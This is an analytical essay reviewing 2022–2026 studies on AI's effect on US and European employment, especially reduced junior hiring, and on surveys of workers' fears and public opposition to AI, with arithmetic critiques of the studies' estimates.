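Employment changes with the number of people who join and the number who leave. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 junior bookkeepers, of whom 30 percent leave each year for other jobs or promotions. The firms normally hire 30 replacements. If AI lets them manage with 24, they have 94 junior bookkeepers after one year, 90 after two and 87 after three. Employment eventually settles at

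yearly hires / share leaving each year = 24 / 0.30 = 80

The group has shrunk by a fifth through reduced hiring, without anyone losing a job. Layoff statistics don't include the applicants who would otherwise have been hired.

ADP's records fit this account. Since 2022, a gap in hiring rates has opened between more and less exposed young workers. The rate at which workers left their jobs fell in both groups, by at least as much in the more exposed group. ProMarket reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where highly exposed employers have slowed junior hiring without large layoffs. Swedish rules generally require firms to dismiss the most recently hired workers first, which limits their choice of whom to dismiss. Firms can avoid this constraint by leaving vacancies unfilled.

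The same arithmetic offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. If only 10 percent of older bookkeepers leave each year, the firms normally replace 10 out of 100. If the firms cut that hiring by a fifth too, they have about 95 older bookkeepers after three years, compared with 87 juniors. Any general slowdown in hiring will therefore reduce employment of young workers first. It could also reduce employment more in exposed jobs, because more of them require a degree and people enter them later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

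Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs. SIEPR doubts this and suggests that many were freeing up money to invest in AI or cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Human resources executives say that AI has had more effect on hiring and on merging roles than on layoffs.

### Studies that find little effect

Unemployment data show no sign of job losses caused by AI. SIEPR calculates that the unemployment rate rose after 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against mass layoffs, but the comparison leaves out graduates looking for a first job, because they have no previous occupation to classify by exposure. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

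In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to data on their employers. According to SIEPR, they found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. This suggests that job losses can't be inferred from adoption alone, although the study dates from 2025.

Economists draw different conclusions from a 2026 study of Californian unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that exposure to AI has had little effect on layoffs overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. Both can be right, since a rise in one group may be too small to show in the total. If the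 rise is real, employers are adjusting through layoffs as well as hiring.

Hartley and colleagues made their own estimates for 85 groups of occupations, using job postings collected by the data company Lightcast and the government's monthly household survey. To make the results easier to read, they converted exposure scores into *predicted adoption*, the share of workers expected to use AI in an occupation with a given score. A difference of 0.30 on Eloundou and colleagues' scale corresponds to 10 percentage points of predicted adoption.

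A 10-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with a 2.7 percent fall in job postings, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error excludes falls of more than about 8 percent. For layoffs, the monthly chance of moving from a job into unemployment, normally about 1.1 percent, rose by 0.14 percentage points. This rise is not statistically significant either, and the data exclude increases above 0.37 points. Audoly and colleagues at the New York Fed reached a similar conclusion about postings, but they also used Lightcast's data, so their result is not fully independent.

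Hartley and colleagues say they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear, but their limits are looser than that suggests. An increase of 0.37 points would raise the monthly risk of unemployment by a third. The 8 percent limit on the fall in job postings is for occupations only 0.30 apart in exposure. Computer and mathematical occupations average 0.94, so the same estimates allow their postings to fall by more than 20 percent relative to an occupation with a score of zero. The analysis also doesn't separate entry-level jobs from others, so it could easily miss a decline limited to young workers.

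### When Anthropic's scores give a different answer

Hartley and colleagues repeated the analysis with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which takes into account what people use Claude for. In this version, a ten-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with an 11 percent fall in job postings, significant at the 1 percent level. The estimates for layoffs remained statistically insignificant.

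The two results on postings are closer than the figures of 2.7 and 11 percent make them appear. Observed exposure scores are much lower on average, so ten points of predicted adoption covers more of their range. A fairer approach is to use the coefficients to compare computer and mathematical occupations with an occupation that scores zero.

| | Eloundou and colleagues' score | Anthropic's observed exposure |
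|---|---|---|
| Fall in postings per ten points of predicted adoption | 2.7% | 11% |
| Difference in score equal to ten points | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average score of computer and mathematical occupations | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Implied fall in postings for these occupations | about 8% | about 9% |

Both scores imply nearly the same fall, but the second estimate is much more precise. The first is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 9 percent, while the second is compatible only with falls of roughly 3 to 15 percent.

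Hartley and colleagues discount the second estimate because Anthropic's scores depend on actual use. Firms may use AI most in occupations where they were already under pressure to cut labour costs. In that case, falling demand for workers would lead to AI use, not the other way round. The earlier scores measure only what a language model could do, so this problem affects them less.

The objection is reasonable but only partly convincing. Anthropic published its scores in March 2026, a year after the postings data end, so hiring trends could have influenced them. But a task counts once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, and it's not obvious why a hiring slump would cause that.

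A more likely problem is that some third factor affected both. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, and technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic before cutting back. Scores made without usage data don't solve this, because they rate computer jobs as highly exposed too. Dropping those jobs would be a useful test, but Hartley and colleagues don't include it in their checks.

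The 11 percent result therefore doesn't establish that AI reduced postings, but it is too strong to set aside. Hartley and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that their findings hold with an alternative exposure measure, which is true for layoffs but not for postings.

Another study that used Anthropic's data found no detectable effect on employment up to 2025. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead estimated that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations. They found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is odd because AI exposure is generally higher in well-paid jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relation between exposure and base pay, so the wage result needs confirmation.

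### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, looked for lost jobs in a simpler way, by comparing US white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at that pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

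The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. These findings fit the payroll data, but the report says higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may also have contributed.

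The 700,000 is a count of jobs, whereas the 1.5 million depends on an assumed trend that nobody can observe. Earlier in 2026, Burning Glass's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had estimated a shortfall twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which compared employment in finance, information, and professional and business services with its pre-pandemic trend. He argued that over-hiring wasn't the main cause, because these sectors had only just returned to the trend by late 2022 before falling behind again. That is a fair point about the totals, but being on trend doesn't show that firms needed everyone they had hired.

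Output in these sectors kept growing while employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). This would be expected if AI were replacing labour and demand had not risen enough to make up for it, but also if firms had hired too many people and then managed without them. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, and ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month, too late to have started the decline.

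### How old the evidence is

Even the newest of these datasets ended months before December 2026, and some are much older.

| Evidence | Latest data |
|---|---|
| Survey comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2024 |
| Hartley and colleagues, job postings | February 2025 |
| Hartley and colleagues, layoffs | November 2025 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, résumés | 2025 |
| Edlich and Slok, wages and employment | 2025 |
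| Burning Glass Institute, entry-level postings | June 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls | June 2026 |

The age of the data matters most for the studies that find no effect. Hartley and colleagues' data on job postings end almost a year before the improvement in AI agents that Acemoglu dated to around the turn of 2026. The small effect they estimate for postings reflects how employers responded to chatbots and early coding tools, and it can't rule out a larger response to agents.

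Firms also need time to respond to a new model. About 20 percent of US firms use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data cited by SIEPR, though large firms use it more. Even the June 2026 payroll data therefore mostly reflect decisions employers made with older models and limited experience of using them.

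## Do the workers most exposed to AI feel the most threatened?

Workers in jobs highly exposed to AI are slightly more likely than other workers to expect it to take their job, but most in both groups don't expect this. An exposure score therefore predicts poorly how threatened any one person feels.

### A 20 percent chance of losing the job

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, asking them to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 21 percent in occupations that score high on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure, and 16 percent in the others.

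Workers who don't use AI at work put their risk at 18 percent on average, but 53 percent of them put it below 5 percent. The other 47 percent must therefore have averaged at least 33 percent, and they account for most of the overall average. Some of them may have answered 50 because they had no idea.

To show how high 20 percent is, Hartley and colleagues compare it with the risk of losing a job for any reason, but their three versions of this benchmark don't agree. In their introduction, they put workers' expected risk at 16 to 18 percent a year. Later they cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers expected 13 percent over twelve months, and a government survey that found an actual rate of 16 percent. In their conclusion, they write that 20 percent slightly exceeds the *two-year* rate from all causes.

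The last version is hard to square with the others. If 16 percent of workers lose a job each year, and last year's losers are no more at risk than anyone else, the two-year risk is

1 − (1 − 0.16)² = 0.29

or 29 percent. Starting from 13 percent, it is 24 percent. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because some people lose jobs repeatedly. Still, over the same two years, the fear of AI looks smaller than the total risk, not larger. It remains very high. If workers expect a total risk of 24 percent and a risk from AI of 20, they are blaming AI for about four fifths of the danger and leaving little for recessions, bankruptcies and everything else that costs people their jobs.

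### How much exposure explains

The gap between 21 and 16 percent is tiny compared with the differences between individual workers. About half of all respondents answered below 5 percent while the average was 20, so the answers must have a variance of at least 215 or so. If the two exposure groups are equally large, the share of the variation that exposure explains is at most

(5 / 2)² / 215 = 0.03

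or 3 percent. A finer exposure measure would explain a little more than this two-way split, but not enough to change the picture.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Among white-collar workers, 40 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers, while 57 percent of white-collar workers thought it unlikely. Jacobs says this pattern is in "complete alignment" with the evidence on where AI can automate work. The direction agrees, but his counts imply a correlation of only 0.11 between having a white-collar job and expecting replacement, so job type accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in expectations.

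Perceived threat follows exposure more clearly in averages for occupations, where differences between individuals partly cancel out. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude users described their hopes and fears in their own words, and Claude inferred each person's occupation and whether they thought AI was replacing them or soon would. The share who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points with each 10-point increase in observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

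The slope suggests a smaller difference than that ratio does. Computer programmers have an observed exposure of 75 percent, so the slope implies that they mention the threat only about 10 percentage points more often than people in a job with zero exposure. The data also come only from Claude users who chose to answer, and nobody asked them directly whether they feared for their job. Anyone who worried about AI but didn't mention it would count as unworried.

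*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24 percent of workers in Britain expected to lose from AI and 10 percent expected to gain. These expectations correlated with how exposed their occupations were, but education, sex, age and sector also mattered.

People's fears follow the newer exposure scores rather than Frey and Osborne's. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 46 percent of the British public expect AI to replace computer programmers or reduce their number, compared with 20 percent for retail assistants and 10 percent for truck drivers. Frey and Osborne had rated software developers as far safer than retail salespeople or truck drivers. The question was about AI, though, so some respondents may not have thought of driverless trucks.

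### Are people who use AI more afraid of it?

Hartley and colleagues found that workers who use AI on the job saw a 25 percent chance of losing their job to it, compared with 18 percent for other workers. Among users, those who spent ten more hours a week with AI put the chance 3.2 percentage points higher, even when compared with people of similar age and education in the same broad group of occupations.

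Hartley and colleagues think people learn how well AI could do their job by using it. As evidence, they report that users with above-average fear were more likely than those with below-average fear to use AI for programming (17 percent against 13) and for designing technology (19 against 13), and much less likely to use it for writing (34 against 49). They argue that someone who has AI draft an email experiences it as an assistant, while a programmer sees it do the central part of the job.

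Their figures for single occupations fit this less well. Software developers who use AI put their risk at 26 percent, hardly more than the average user. Marketing agents, who are among those most likely to use AI for writing, put theirs at 38 percent, and lawyers, who also use it mainly for writing, at 11 percent. Some of these groups are tiny (there were 14 marketing agents), so this isn't strong evidence against the theory either. But the fearful users were also nearly twice as likely to say they used AI for maintaining equipment, and watching a chatbot take over one's job doesn't easily explain that. Careless respondents who tick odd boxes and type a number near 50 would produce the same pattern. Hartley and colleagues used attention checks, but these rarely catch every careless respondent.

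The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, surveyed over 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Workers who don't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to their career, which seems to show that the workers most exposed to AI feel less threatened by it.

The wording of the questions probably explains most of this disagreement. EIG asked people to choose whether AI was a threat to their career opportunities or job satisfaction, an opportunity, or neither. A programmer might enjoy her work more with AI but think there is a 25 percent chance that she will lose her job to it. She would raise the average fear in Hartley and colleagues' survey, but may well choose "opportunity" in EIG's.

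In spring 2025, Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter led a survey that asked more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries whether they saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, an opportunity or both. About a third gave each answer, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. In Britain, 48 percent of non-users saw only a threat, compared with 21 percent of users.

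Sorting the surveys by what people had to answer makes the results more consistent.

| Question about the respondent's own work | Who felt more threatened |
|---|---|
| Chance of losing the job to AI in two years (Hartley and colleagues) | More exposed workers (21% v 16%); users at work (25% v 18%) |
| Is AI likely to replace the job within ten years? (Jacobs) | White-collar workers (40% v 29%) |
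| Worried about AI replacing the job? (King's College London) | Graduates (45% v 34%) |
| Is AI a threat or an opportunity for the career? (EIG) | Non-users (by 18 points); people earning under $50,000 (by 8 to 9 points) |
| Is AI a threat or an opportunity for job security? (University of Exeter, British results) | Non-users (48% v 21%); people who consider themselves working class (58% v 32%) |

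Whether the workers most exposed to AI feel the most threatened depends a good deal on what pollsters mean by a threat. When researchers ask about replacement, educated office workers feel the most threatened, as exposure scores would predict. When researchers ask people to weigh threat against opportunity, those with low pay or little experience of AI feel the most threatened. Even if they don't expect a chatbot to do their work, they may see no benefit in AI for themselves, or doubt that they could find another good job if they lost theirs.

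The surveys also define users differently. EIG counted anyone who uses AI at home or at work, which was 64 percent of its sample, though only 36 percent used it for their job. The roughly 28 percent who used it only at home count as users in EIG's comparison but as non-users in Hartley and colleagues'. EIG's non-users are the third of workers who have no regular contact with AI.

The two teams also accounted for different things. The difference between 25 and 18 percent is a simple comparison of averages, so it may partly reflect greater AI use by people in exposed occupations. Hartley and colleagues held occupation constant only when comparing heavy users with light ones. EIG accounted for beliefs, income and politics, but sorted jobs only into white-collar, blue-collar and service work. Neither team compared users and non-users who do the same job. The survey dates may also matter a little.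 Hartley and colleagues first asked non-users about their fear in March 2026, while EIG asked about earnings in 2024, which suggests it ran its survey in 2025.

### Pessimism and experience

EIG found that people who were pessimistic about work in general were more afraid of AI. Workers who were dissatisfied with their career, who thought good jobs were hard to find, or who believed America no longer values hard work were each 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to see AI as a threat to their career. Age and education made no detectable difference.

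EIG writes that such beliefs explain about 45 percent of concern about one's own career, AI use another 37 to 38 percent, and personal characteristics 16 to 17 percent. These percentages add up to about 100 because they are shares of what EIG's model explains, and the article doesn't say how much that is. If the model explained a fifth of the differences in concern between people, beliefs would account for 9 percent of those differences. The ranking still suggests that pessimism matters more than personal characteristics. But concern about AI could cause the pessimism, since someone who expects AI to take her job has a reason to think good jobs are hard to find.

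An experiment provides better evidence on the effect of using AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly chose some of 1,041 British adults to try generative AI in July 2023. Trying it did not make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology. Because they were chosen at random, the result can't be explained by optimists being keener to use AI, an explanation that none of the surveys can rule out. However, a short trial is very different from watching AI do one's work for months. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* also warns that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and more companies use it.

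Two Anthropic surveys had conflicting results, even though both covered Claude users. In the one based on 81,000 interviews, people who reported the largest speed gains felt more threatened than those who reported modest gains, which fits Hartley and colleagues' explanation. People whom AI had slowed down were also worried. Some were artists and writers who did not find AI useful in their own work but expected it to make paid work harder to find.

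In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they use Claude. Those who handed over the most work to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year, yet they were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. One possible reason is that 23 percent of respondents were in management occupations, and many of the managers in the earlier interviews ran their own business. An owner who automates the bookkeeping keeps the savings and can't be dismissed, unlike an employed bookkeeper who does the same.

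### My job and everyone else's

More people see AI as a threat to jobs in general than to their own. In EIG's survey, 42 percent said AI threatened the availability or quality of jobs, while 24 percent said it threatened their own career. In April 2026, King's College London found a larger gap among British workers, 69 percent of whom worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, while 38 percent worried that AI would replace them.

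Expectations for jobs in general have also worsened. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent. Only 5 percent of all adults expected more jobs. Comparing this 71 percent with the 24 percent who fear for their career would exaggerate the gap, because Pew asked what people expected to happen over 20 years, not whether they were worried.

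Workers aren't necessarily fooling themselves when more of them say that AI threatens jobs in general than say it threatens their own, though people often take this gap as proof that they are. Suppose AI is going to eliminate a quarter of all jobs, and everybody knows which ones. Everyone would then say that AI threatens jobs in general, only a quarter would say that it threatens their own, and all of them would be right. To detect self-deception, pollsters would have to ask workers what share of jobs AI will eliminate and how likely they are to lose their own to it. In a representative sample, the average answers to the two questions should match.

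Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, makes the same argument in mathematical form, and then looks at how the gap changes with experience. He considers three explanations:

- The threat to one's own job is too abstract until one has seen what AI can do. The gap should then shrink with use.
- People reassure themselves, and those who know AI's weaknesses have more material to do it with. The gap should then grow with use.
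- People have a fixed tendency to think that bad things happen to others. Use should then make no difference.

Ford analyzed a Pew survey of 5,145 employed Americans. Among those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59 percent of heavy AI users also expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49 percent of light users. Among those who expected no major impact on workers generally, about 9 percent expected one on themselves, regardless of how much they used AI. Ford concludes that people come to see AI as a threat to themselves as they use it, so the gap between what they expect for workers generally and for themselves will probably close as more people use it.

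The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Pew carried out the survey in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, yet 35 percent of these workers counted as using AI several times a day or more. Most of them must have meant tools such as phone assistants and recommendations, and people don't learn from using those whether AI can do their job. A "major impact" can also be a welcome one. Ford also admits that heavy users may simply have more exposed jobs, which he couldn't check because he had no exposure scores for their occupations.

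Jacobs's survey gives a better reason to doubt that a fixed human tendency explains the whole gap. He combined several questions into one index of threat to people's own work and another of threat to society. British and American workers saw AI as a greater threat to society than to their own work, but workers in Denmark and especially India saw it as a greater threat to their own work. The indices also cover topics such as politics and the quality of jobs in one's industry, so their levels aren't strictly comparable, but it would be odd for a universal tendency to reverse between countries.

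The Indian results also help reconcile Hartley and colleagues' findings with the other surveys. Indian workers who used AI in their job felt 0.28 standard deviations more personally threatened than those who didn't, but saw 0.17 standard deviations less threat to society. Using AI could plausibly have both effects, because someone who works with it every day can conclude that it does her job alarmingly well and that it is useful to the country. The Indian sample was mostly urban and university-educated, though, so the results may not apply to other workers.

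Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026) of 51,993 people in November and December 2025 also found less worry about society among American AI users. Overall, 64 percent worried that AI would displace jobs, more than worried about any of the other 19 harms listed. The share was 54 percent among people who use AI at work every day and 70 percent among those who don't use it at all. But worry also rose with education, and people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less. Educated people use AI more, so if using AI reduces worry, something else must make them more worried, and their jobs' exposure to AI is a good candidate.

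In the King's College London survey, 63 percent of senior decision-makers in British businesses worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 45 percent worried about jobs in their own organisation. They know their own firm's plans, whereas most of what they know about the wider economy comes from the news. Workers presumably also know more about their own workplace than about the wider economy.

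### Error or foresight?

As a literal forecast, the average fear has been much too high so far. Hartley and colleagues began asking AI users in early 2025 how likely they were to lose their job to AI within two years, so the earliest forecasts run out in early 2027. If those first respondents were as worried as the average user, about a quarter of them would have to lose their job to AI by then for the forecast to be right. Layoffs in the available data are nowhere near that level.

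Workers report far fewer job losses to AI than they expect. Dixon (2026), in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, surveyed 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The true figure is probably higher, because the survey excluded people who had lost a job to AI and not found another. People may also not know why their employer let them go. But even three times as many would be 9 percent over three and a half years, compared with the 20 percent that workers expect over two years.

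The answers from March 2026 cover the period to March 2028, so they could still come true. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing losses that haven't arrived yet or misreading their own experience with AI. It would take a very sharp change for the average worker to be right. A 20 percent risk over two years is roughly 10 percent a year, so people would have to lose their jobs to AI alone at nearly two thirds of the current rate of job loss from all causes.

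Workers have been better at judging who is at risk than how large the risk is. Exposed workers are more afraid than others. In both of Anthropic's surveys of Claude users, people early in their careers were the most worried, and this is the group whose employment has fallen in exposed occupations. Most of that fall seems to have come from reduced hiring, which a question about losing one's job doesn't measure. A junior bookkeeper whose firm has stopped recruiting may keep her job but struggle to find the next one. If she puts her chance of losing her job at 25 percent, that may be a poor estimate of her risk of dismissal but a good estimate of the risk to her career.

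Employers' reports give workers' worries about AI some basis. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that 22 percent of the British employers in the King's College London survey, and 29 percent of the larger ones, had already cut hiring or made roles redundant because of AI. These figures don't show how many jobs were involved, and they rely on employers' own view that AI was the reason.

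People may underestimate how many jobs AI will affect. Horton reports that the British public thought around 35 percent of workers had jobs in which AI could do or improve some of the tasks, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is closer to 70 percent. Yet 57 percent of the public expected AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. Many people seem to imagine AI eliminating a limited set of occupations and leaving the rest unchanged, whereas the exposure scores describe partial changes to many more jobs.

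## Does fear for jobs explain opposition to AI?

Many more people oppose AI than fear for their own jobs, so personal threat can't be the main reason. Fear for jobs in general is common enough to be an important reason. But no study seems to have measured exposure, personal threat and societal threat in the same sample and compared how well they predict opposition, so any answer has to come from combining studies that measured only one or two of them.

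### How many people oppose AI?

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent called it too fast, 8 percent called it too slow and about a quarter thought it was about right. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The parties were much closer in a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, in which 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

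Saying that AI is developing too fast is close to wanting it slowed, so it can reasonably be counted as mild opposition. Worry alone is not necessarily opposition. Pew Research Center found in June that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, but some of them may still want American companies to keep developing it, for instance to stay ahead of China.

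Support for government action is ambiguous too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. A government could do this by restricting AI, or by paying for retraining without restricting AI.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents could choose from three Change.org petitions: one to protect workers from automation and AI, one to promote the technology, and one to do both. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 36 percent chose the petition to protect workers, which is about 1 percent of the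 whole sample. Having to leave the survey for another website probably put some people off, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a poll answer as a commitment.

The same caution applies to a January 2026 survey by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), which also campaigns on AI. In the survey, Americans said they were willing to vote against candidates over AI.

Opposition has become more visible since Battiston and colleagues' survey. On 18 July 2026, Americans held a nationwide protest against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on (GZERO Media, *Welcome to the new digital divide*, 2026). On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*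 (November 2026). The news site Capital B reports that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. None of these complaints is about what AI does, so someone who uses a chatbot every day may well vote against a nearby data centre.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who should oppose AI most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, judged by exposure | Workers in highly exposed occupations | Equal opposition among retired people and workers with low scores |
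| Personal threat | People who expect to lose their own job, whatever their score | Opposition mostly from people who feel safe |
| Societal threat | People who expect AI to destroy jobs in general, even if their own is safe | Equal opposition among people who expect no job losses |

A researcher with all three measures could put them into one regression:

opposition = a + b₁ · exposure + b₂ · personal threat + b₃ · societal threat + controls

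Each *b* is the difference in opposition between people who differ on one measure and are alike on the others. This can mislead if one measure causes another. Suppose exposure makes people afraid for their jobs, and the fear makes them oppose AI. Among people who are equally afraid, exposure makes no difference, so b₁ is zero even though exposure caused the opposition. To find the full effect of exposure, the researcher would also have to run the regression without the two threat measures.

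The chain from exposure through personal fear to opposition is probably weak, because its first link is. In Jacobs's survey, having a white-collar job, a rough stand-in for exposure, had a correlation of only 0.11 with expecting AI to take that job. Even if personal threat and opposition had a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for survey answers, the whole chain would produce a correlation of

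0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055

between exposure and opposition. This would account for 0.3 percent of the differences in opposition between people. A better exposure measure would raise the figure somewhat, but for exposure to matter much, it would have to work in some way other than through fear for one's own job.

In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans planned to use surveys in Britain and the United States to compare two reasons for wanting AI regulated: exposure to AI at work, and concern about the national economy and democracy. This is close to the comparison needed, but they announced it in a conference programme, without results.

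### Do exposed workers want AI restricted?

In the largest relevant survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found no significant difference between occupations in support for regulating AI, even though the comparison included people outside the labour force, who have no job to lose. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States whether AI "requires regulation", and most agreed in every country. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is a risk to society.

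Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in all occupations share the concern about job losses. It's at least as likely that job losses had little to do with the answers, since the question didn't mention them. The finding is also weaker than it looks, because the regression compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If exposed workers want regulation because they see more risk, that comparison would hide the difference between them and other workers. The occupational groups were also broad and had no exposure scores.

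Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Proposals to protect people's safety beat proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points, and this preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. People wanted governments rather than technology firms to write the rules for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. If fear for jobs were the main reason for wanting AI controlled, these preferences should be noticeably stronger for the workplace, but they aren't. However, some respondents may not think of losing a job as a matter of safety.

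Self-interest may even make exposed workers less hostile to AI, because AI can help them as well as replace them. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to improve their earnings and job prospects. They were less likely than others to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. These are views about welfare and parties, not about restricting AI, but one would not expect them from workers who wanted the state to protect them from AI.

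### Pay, education and party

Pay and education complicate all these comparisons. Exposure to language models rises with both, and both are related to attitudes to AI for reasons that may have nothing to do with job loss. Well-paid graduates are more likely to support regulation, so exposed workers would support it more than others even if none of them had ever thought about losing their jobs.

The bias can go in either direction. Lundgren and Tallberg also looked at an elite group with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. Its members preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did. An exposed professional may therefore want more rules for AI but be less inclined to slow it down, so a researcher could find that exposure raises or lowers opposition depending on which question the survey included.

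Party affiliation further complicates the explanation in the United States. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that Democrats work in more exposed occupations than Republicans and use AI more. In late 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats used it at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. Brookings (2026) reports that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, and attributes this to the kinds of jobs there rather than to ideology.

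Sorting of this kind can create a link between exposure and opposition where neither causes the other. Suppose 60 percent of workers in exposed occupations are Democrats and 40 percent are Republicans, with the shares reversed in other occupations. Suppose also that exposure has no effect at all within either party. With AP-NORC's figures of 76 and 54 percent, the share who call AI development too fast would be

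- exposed occupations: 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 54 = 67 percent
- other occupations: 0.4 × 76 + 0.6 × 54 = 63 percent

The 4-point difference in opposition associated with exposure can't be read as the effect of exposure alone, because party, pay and education also play a part. Controlling for these means comparing people who are alike in all three but differ in exposure, such as an accountant and a nurse on the same salary. Such people also differ in many other ways that could affect their views on AI.

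Exposure to automation is a poor explanation for why Americans with less education or income are warier of AI. In *General attitudes toward AI*, an early survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), only 29 percent of people with no more than a high school degree and 33 percent of people with household incomes below $30,000 supported developing AI. GovAI suggested that these groups were less keen because their jobs were easier to automate, citing Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates. But on newer scores of exposure to language models, people with little education are among the least exposed. In EIG's survey, service workers and people earning under $50,000 were still 13 to 19 percentage points more likely than others to call AI a threat to jobs in general. If exposure had caused these attitudes, they should have reversed when the scores did.

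### One's own job or everyone's?

Simple arithmetic limits how much of the opposition can come from fear for one's own job. In EIG's survey, 24 percent of workers called AI a threat to their career. Suppose the same share applies to all adults, and every one of them thinks AI is developing too fast. They would make up 24 of AP-NORC's 64 percentage points. The other 40 points would have to come from the 76 percent who don't feel threatened:

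40 / 76 = 53 percent

So even on this generous assumption, more than half of the people who feel safe would say AI is developing too fast. The two polls covered different populations at different times, but the share who feel threatened would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls from 2025, also found that only a minority worried about AI replacing them.

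Worry about jobs across society is much more widespread. In April 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 2,840 Americans, and 78 percent agreed with a statement of concern about job losses. That is enough people to account for the opposition, but it doesn't show that worry about jobs causes it. If 78 percent of people worry about jobs and 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, about 50 percent will hold both views even if the two are unrelated (0.78 × 0.64 = 0.50).

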